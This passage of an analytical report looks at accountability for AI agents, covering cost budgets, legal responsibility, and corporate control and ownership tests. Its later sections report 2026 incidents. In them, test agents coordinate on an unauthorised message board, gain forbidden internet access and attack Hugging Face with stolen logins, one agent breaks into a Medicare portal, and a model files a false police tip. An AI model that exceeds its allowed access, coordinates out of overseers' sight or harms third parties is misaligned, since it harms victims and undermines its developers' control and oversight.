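To keep that balance, a system must recognise an agent when it returns. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) finds that current frameworks identify an agent by its position in the workflow instead of by a lasting credential.

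A cost listed under "researcher" may therefore come from several programs that held that position at different times. If they all work for the same company, the company's total is still correct. But if an outside contractor's agent fills the position after a retry, the record no longer shows who incurred the cost. A restarted agent should also inherit its predecessor's remaining balance, or every restart would create a new allowance.

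### Work shared between principals

One agent may work for several principals in turn. Resource containers let a program switch containers as it switches tasks, so the work for each request is charged to that request. Snowflake, a cloud data company, offers something similar for AI features that several teams share. According to its *Using budgets for AI features (shared resources)*, an administrator can label users by team, so that if finance and engineering use the same agent, each team's budget counts only its own users' consumption.

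Labels don't determine how to divide the cost of work that benefits both teams. If a $6 search provides data for two reports, charging each team $6 would count the cost twice, while charging only the first team to ask would let the other use the results for free. An equal split of $3 each is simple but may seem unfair if one team would never have paid for the search alone.

The same money can also be counted twice when two agents hire the same sub-agent. Suppose the researcher and the analyst both hire the same reviewer, and each relies on the same unspent $10 in the coordinator's account. The reviewer has $10 available, not $20. Zhu and Wang therefore track where each part of a budget came from and count it only once when two branches lead to the same agent.

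### Several providers and hired agents

An agent may call models from several companies, none of which sees what it spends with the others. If three providers each enforce a limit of $100, the agent can spend $300. The principal can prevent this by sending all calls through one gateway with a single balance. The gateway needs each provider's current prices and accurate usage reports, and any call that bypasses it isn't charged to the balance.

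When an agent hires another principal's agent, the two principals need separate accounts. Suppose the coordinator in the earlier example pays a translation firm $10, and the firm's agent starts sub-agents that cost $14 to run. The market report's budget should lose $10, and the firm should bear the $4 loss. The coordinator needs to reserve only the agreed price. If the firm bills for its actual costs instead, the two sides must agree on a maximum, and the coordinator must reserve all of it. Zhu and Wang describe EpochX, a marketplace that sets aside the payment for a task and releases it when the customer accepts the work.

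It is harder to decide whose free allowance a query should count against than who should pay for it. If a database allows each principal 100 free queries a day and counts the translation firm's queries against the firm, a customer could get 5,000 free queries a day by hiring 50 such firms. If it counts them against the customer, each firm must disclose whom it works for. A sensible rule would count queries against the customer when a contractor only passes them on, and against the contractor when it uses the database for its own service. But the database may not be able to tell these cases apart, for the same reasons that make proxy services hard to trace.

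### What current budget settings count

Snowflake's *Resource budgets for Cortex Agents* describes a monthly budget for a single agent. Because Snowflake checks spending only periodically, it can take up to eight hours to enforce a limit, or two with a faster option. An agent that uses 100 credits an hour could therefore exceed its budget by 800 credits before users lose access to it. The customer must write the procedure that withdraws access, and according to the documentation, users may still reach the agent through another role.

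The agent's budget leaves out requests that start in CoWork, another Snowflake product, and are then passed to the agent. Snowflake counts their cost towards CoWork, so an administrator who wants the full cost must include both products.

Khan notes that a session budget on Amazon's Bedrock service can stop spending on Bedrock but can't set separate limits for agents within a session or cover other providers. Popular agent frameworks often limit the number of steps instead of the cost. Khan tested the step limits in three frameworks and two tools that checked costs after each call, and each let spending exceed a 2-cent budget in all 30 runs. Khan's own software always stayed within the budget, but a simple counter that reserved money before each call worked equally well for a single agent.

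| Setting | What it counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflake budget for an agent | Use charged to that agent | Requests that start in another product |
| Snowflake budget for labelled users | Those users' consumption of selected AI features | Consumption by users without the label |
| Bedrock session budget, according to Khan | Spending within one session | Spending with other providers |
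| Step limit in an agent framework | Steps taken by the agent | The cost of each step |

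## Who counts as the responsible party in law and after an incident

A budget can show which account paid for an agent's work, but the account holder may not be responsible for the result. An agent's technical principal is whoever controls the key or account it acts through. Its legal principal is the person or organisation that a court or regulator can hold responsible. The two are the same for a shopkeeper who runs one agent from one account, but they differ when a thief uses a customer's key, or when a subsidiary holds an account and its parent company gives the orders. The agent can't be the legal principal, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it.

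### Five candidates

The user is the natural party to hold responsible if they asked for something unlawful, but less so if the request was harmless and the agent chose an unlawful way to carry it out. For example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 while working on a request to research medical spending.

The company that deploys an agent decides what it may do and how closely to supervise it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about a reduced fare. The tribunal rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

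The model's developer can correct a fault for every customer at once, but it rarely knows what each customer has connected the model to. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, lets people harmed by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving carelessness. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, gives developers a role in identifying and reducing risks but doesn't make them liable for downstream harm, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

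A reseller may be the only party that an AI provider can identify, even though the reseller's customers wrote the requests. One workable rule would hold the reseller responsible unless it names the customer, which would give it a reason to keep records. The rule would do little against resellers in countries where the provider can't enforce a judgment.

A parent company may direct a subsidiary's agents and profit from them, but the law normally treats the two companies as separate persons. If a subsidiary with $1 million in assets causes $50 million of damage, the parent usually loses only what it put into the subsidiary, unless a court finds that the parent took part in the harm or abused the separation. Splitting a business among ten companies can therefore limit each claim to one company's assets, much as opening ten accounts lets one user get ten times a per-account cap. Some laws prevent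 this by counting related companies together.

### California's test of control

SB 53 places most of its duties on large developers. According to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025), these are companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they manage risk.

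The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53, 2025) defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another, directly or through intermediaries. This includes a developer's parent, subsidiaries and sister companies, so moving the sales business into a new company doesn't reduce the total revenue counted. A company that hires a contractor to train a frontier model still counts as a developer, because the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* says the term covers anyone who "trained or initiated the training" of such a model.

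One organization can control another without owning a majority of its shares. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about 26% of the business but could still appoint its board. The two would count as one party under a test of control, but not under a test of majority ownership.

### The 50% rule in US export controls

American export controls use ownership instead. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) restricts exports to businesses on its Entity List. Under a rule it published that September, the same restrictions apply automatically to any company in which listed businesses together own at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Before the rule, according to the law firm Fenwick, the department's lists did not cover subsidiaries on the basis of ownership, although the Treasury's sanctions did.

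Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risk, explains how the stakes add up. If one listed company owns 35% of company C and another owns 15%, they own 50% together, so the rule covers C. If C owns half of company D, the rule covers D too, even though the listed companies' combined economic share of D is only 25%. The calculation starts afresh at each level, so a small difference at the top can change the result for a whole chain. If the listed companies together owned 49% of C, the rule would cover neither C nor D.

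Ownership is easier to verify than control, but an ownership test doesn't cover a company that a listed party controls without owning half of it. It also applies only to companies below the listed one in the ownership chain, so a listed AI lab's unlisted parent can set up a second lab that the rule doesn't cover. California's test would group the two labs together because the same parent controls both.

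Under the rule, an exporter who knows that a listed party owns part of a customer must find out how much, and must get a licence if the exporter can't. This is stricter than most systems that count accounts, which treat accounts as separate until evidence links them. It makes hiding the size of a stake less useful, but it also delays honest companies with complicated ownership.

The government suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of trade talks with China, and has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. During the suspension, a company that acts as a front or shell for a listed one would probably still break the law, but the government would have to show what the company did. Under the 50% rule, it would only have to show who owns the company.

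### A threshold met only after aggregation

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other work to improve the model before release, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by dividing the training into stages. California's count also includes fine-tuning, according to PolicyRisk. Both laws count operations per model, regardless of how many accounts the developer used.

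Suppose a lab trains one model in successive stages, using three accounts at each of five cloud providers, and runs 8 × 10²⁴ operations on each account.

| Accounts added together | Operations | Above the EU's 10²⁵? | Above California's 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 8 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| Three accounts at one provider | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| All 15 accounts | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |

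Suppose also that the lab had revenue of $150 million last year, its parent $300 million and a sister company $100 million. None reached $500 million alone, but their combined $550 million makes the lab a large developer under California law.

### Asking cloud providers to identify their customers

The lab in this example knows its total and must count it honestly. To check the figure, a regulator would need help from the companies that rent out the hardware. Several proposals would therefore require cloud providers to identify their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identities of foreign customers and of the people who ultimately own or control them, and report certain large training runs.

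Computing power is worth counting because it is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, each account in the example needs about 5.6 million hours of chip time, which costs about $11 million. A provider has few customers of that size, so it could check them thoroughly and leave small ones alone.

However, a provider that links all three of the lab's accounts still sees only 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. To discover that the run exceeds California's threshold, the five providers must share their records or report to a common authority. Some large cloud companies also develop AI models, so customers might reasonably fear that sharing records would reveal their plans to competitors.

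The number of hours also doesn't show what a customer used them for. A company that answers millions of users' questions may need as many hours as one that trains a model. To find out, the provider would have to trust the customer's description or inspect work that the customer expects to keep private. A lab could also avoid the check by buying its own chips or renting them in a country without such a rule.

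Tracing a customer's owners costs money, but export controls may soon require some of this work. According to the National Law Review, once the suspension of the 50% rule ends, cloud hosting may need official permission if a listed entity owns half or more of the customer's parent or subsidiary. The objections to checking every customer are stronger than those to checking only customers who spend millions on computing.

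### How OpenAI learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face

In three incidents in the summer of 2026, the responsible company was clear once someone had traced the agents. In each case, the company that developed the model had also deployed it.

The largest incident began on 8 July, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

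Many of the agents took assignments from one another. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and nine agents in a random sample of 30 had received work that originated with it. A record of who instructed whom would often lead to this agent, though no person had put it in charge. But OpenAI had started all the agents, so counting by principal would give one attacker instead of 700.

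The identities the agents used pointed to parties other than their operator. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the agents found login details for Hugging Face users on the internet and stored files in an account at another organisation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

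On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its agents. A day later it found Hugging Face login details among files saved from the outside account. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the login details and learned that they had already been revoked because of the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. This evidence is strong because the two companies collected it separately. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

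OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its importance. The law usually treats what employees learn in their work as the company's knowledge, so a company can't normally plead ignorance because one team failed to tell another.

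METR's investigation is better evidence of what the agents did than of who was at fault. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI gave three investigators six days on its premises, set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. It took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

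### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia police

The other two incidents were much smaller, but the victims took far longer to learn who was responsible.

On 19 June an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents that a minister released in November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses to collect security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

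In its email, OpenAI acknowledged that one of its models had entered the system and said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, he was disappointed by the late disclosure.

The Philadelphia incident happened on 18 July, during a test in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders and indicated that it might have information about a case. According to the Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and had never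 reached an investigator. Anthropic acknowledged that its model had sent the tip and said it was changing the model's training.

| Incident | Date of the act | Company informed the victim | Days between | How the company traced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July, when agents first ran code on its servers | 20 July | 9 | Evidence from both companies matched |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September | 83 | OpenAI reviewed past runs |
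| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 | Anthropic identified its own model's action |

In the last two cases, the victims learned who was responsible only because the companies told them. Companies don't always volunteer this information. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also hijacked a German wiki, and that the company confirmed this only after Reuters published the story.

A legal deadline for telling victims would help, but only after a company has noticed the problem. European data protection law gives organisations 72 hours to report many data breaches to a regulator. If the same limit had applied from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard from OpenAI by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, so companies also need to monitor their agents more closely.

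### California's suit against OpenAI

Acknowledging that an agent caused harm is different from accepting legal liability. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November 2026. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices.

The suit accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Because these claims concern the company's own conduct, they avoid a difficulty with many computer crime laws, which require that a person knowingly gained unauthorised access. OpenAI maintains that no human directed its agents' actions, but that is a weak defence against a claim that it should have supervised them better.

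Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing both the OpenAI Foundation and the company the foundation controls, OpenAI Group PBC. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. California wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law.

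This penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If the whole attack is one violation, the two defendants would pay $5,000 in total. If each of the 700 agents counts separately, they would pay $3.5 million. If the violation is a misleading statement and the court counts each of a million people who relied on it, they would pay $5 billion. SB 53 combines related companies when checking whether they exceed a threshold, but here the state would collect more by treating the defendants as separate, because each owes its own penalty.

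OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes him as saying that OpenAI has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. The fact that other labs have the same problem may be a reason for industry-wide rules, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's precautions were adequate. It arguably supports the claim that the company could have foreseen the attack.

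### A stolen key

If Hugging Face had held the owner of the login details responsible for every action taken with them, innocent users would have been blamed for what OpenAI's agents did. Login details may be the best evidence a service has at first, so it is reasonable to suspend a stolen account before anyone knows who is using it. Making its owner pay is harder to justify. American law limits what a credit card holder owes for unauthorised charges to $50, which leaves most of the loss with companies that can detect fraud. A similar limit for agents' keys would protect careful owners and still give them a small reason to report a theft quickly. It would also need an exception for people who lend their keys and then falsely report them stolen.

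### A shell company

Anthropic reported that MiniMax ran a proxy service through a shell company. Whether the law would treat the two companies as linked depends on the test it applies. California's definition would make them affiliates if investigators could prove that MiniMax controlled the shell, regardless of who owned its shares. The 50% rule would restrict the shell only if listed companies owned at least half of it, and only once the suspension ends. MiniMax could avoid the 50% rule by giving 51% of the shell to a friendly investor and keeping control by contract.

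Neither test helps a provider that doesn't know the two companies are connected, and a business credential might not reveal the connection. A law can require companies to declare who controls them, but a company that lies to an AI provider may lie in its declaration too. The declaration is still useful because the authorities can pursue a company more easily for a proven lie than for the conduct the lie was meant to hide.

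### An agent that hires another principal's agent

Suppose a publisher's agent hires a translation firm's agent, and the firm's agent breaks into a dictionary company's database to finish the job. The database's logs lead to the translation firm. The firm chose its agent's permissions, so it is the natural party to hold responsible, just as a contractor is usually responsible for its own staff. The publisher should share responsibility if its agent asked for the break-in, or if the publisher knew the firm's agents had done this before.

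A contract can require the firm to repay the publisher for any damages, but it can't take away the dictionary company's right to sue either of them. If the firm has $10,000 and the damage is $200,000, the dictionary company will try to recover the rest from the publisher. If customers were never liable for the shortfall, they could send their riskiest work to contractors with no money, but if they were always liable, few would let their agents hire anyone they hadn't checked. A compromise would be to hold the publisher liable for the shortfall only if it hired a firm without insurance or failed to keep a record of what its agent requested.
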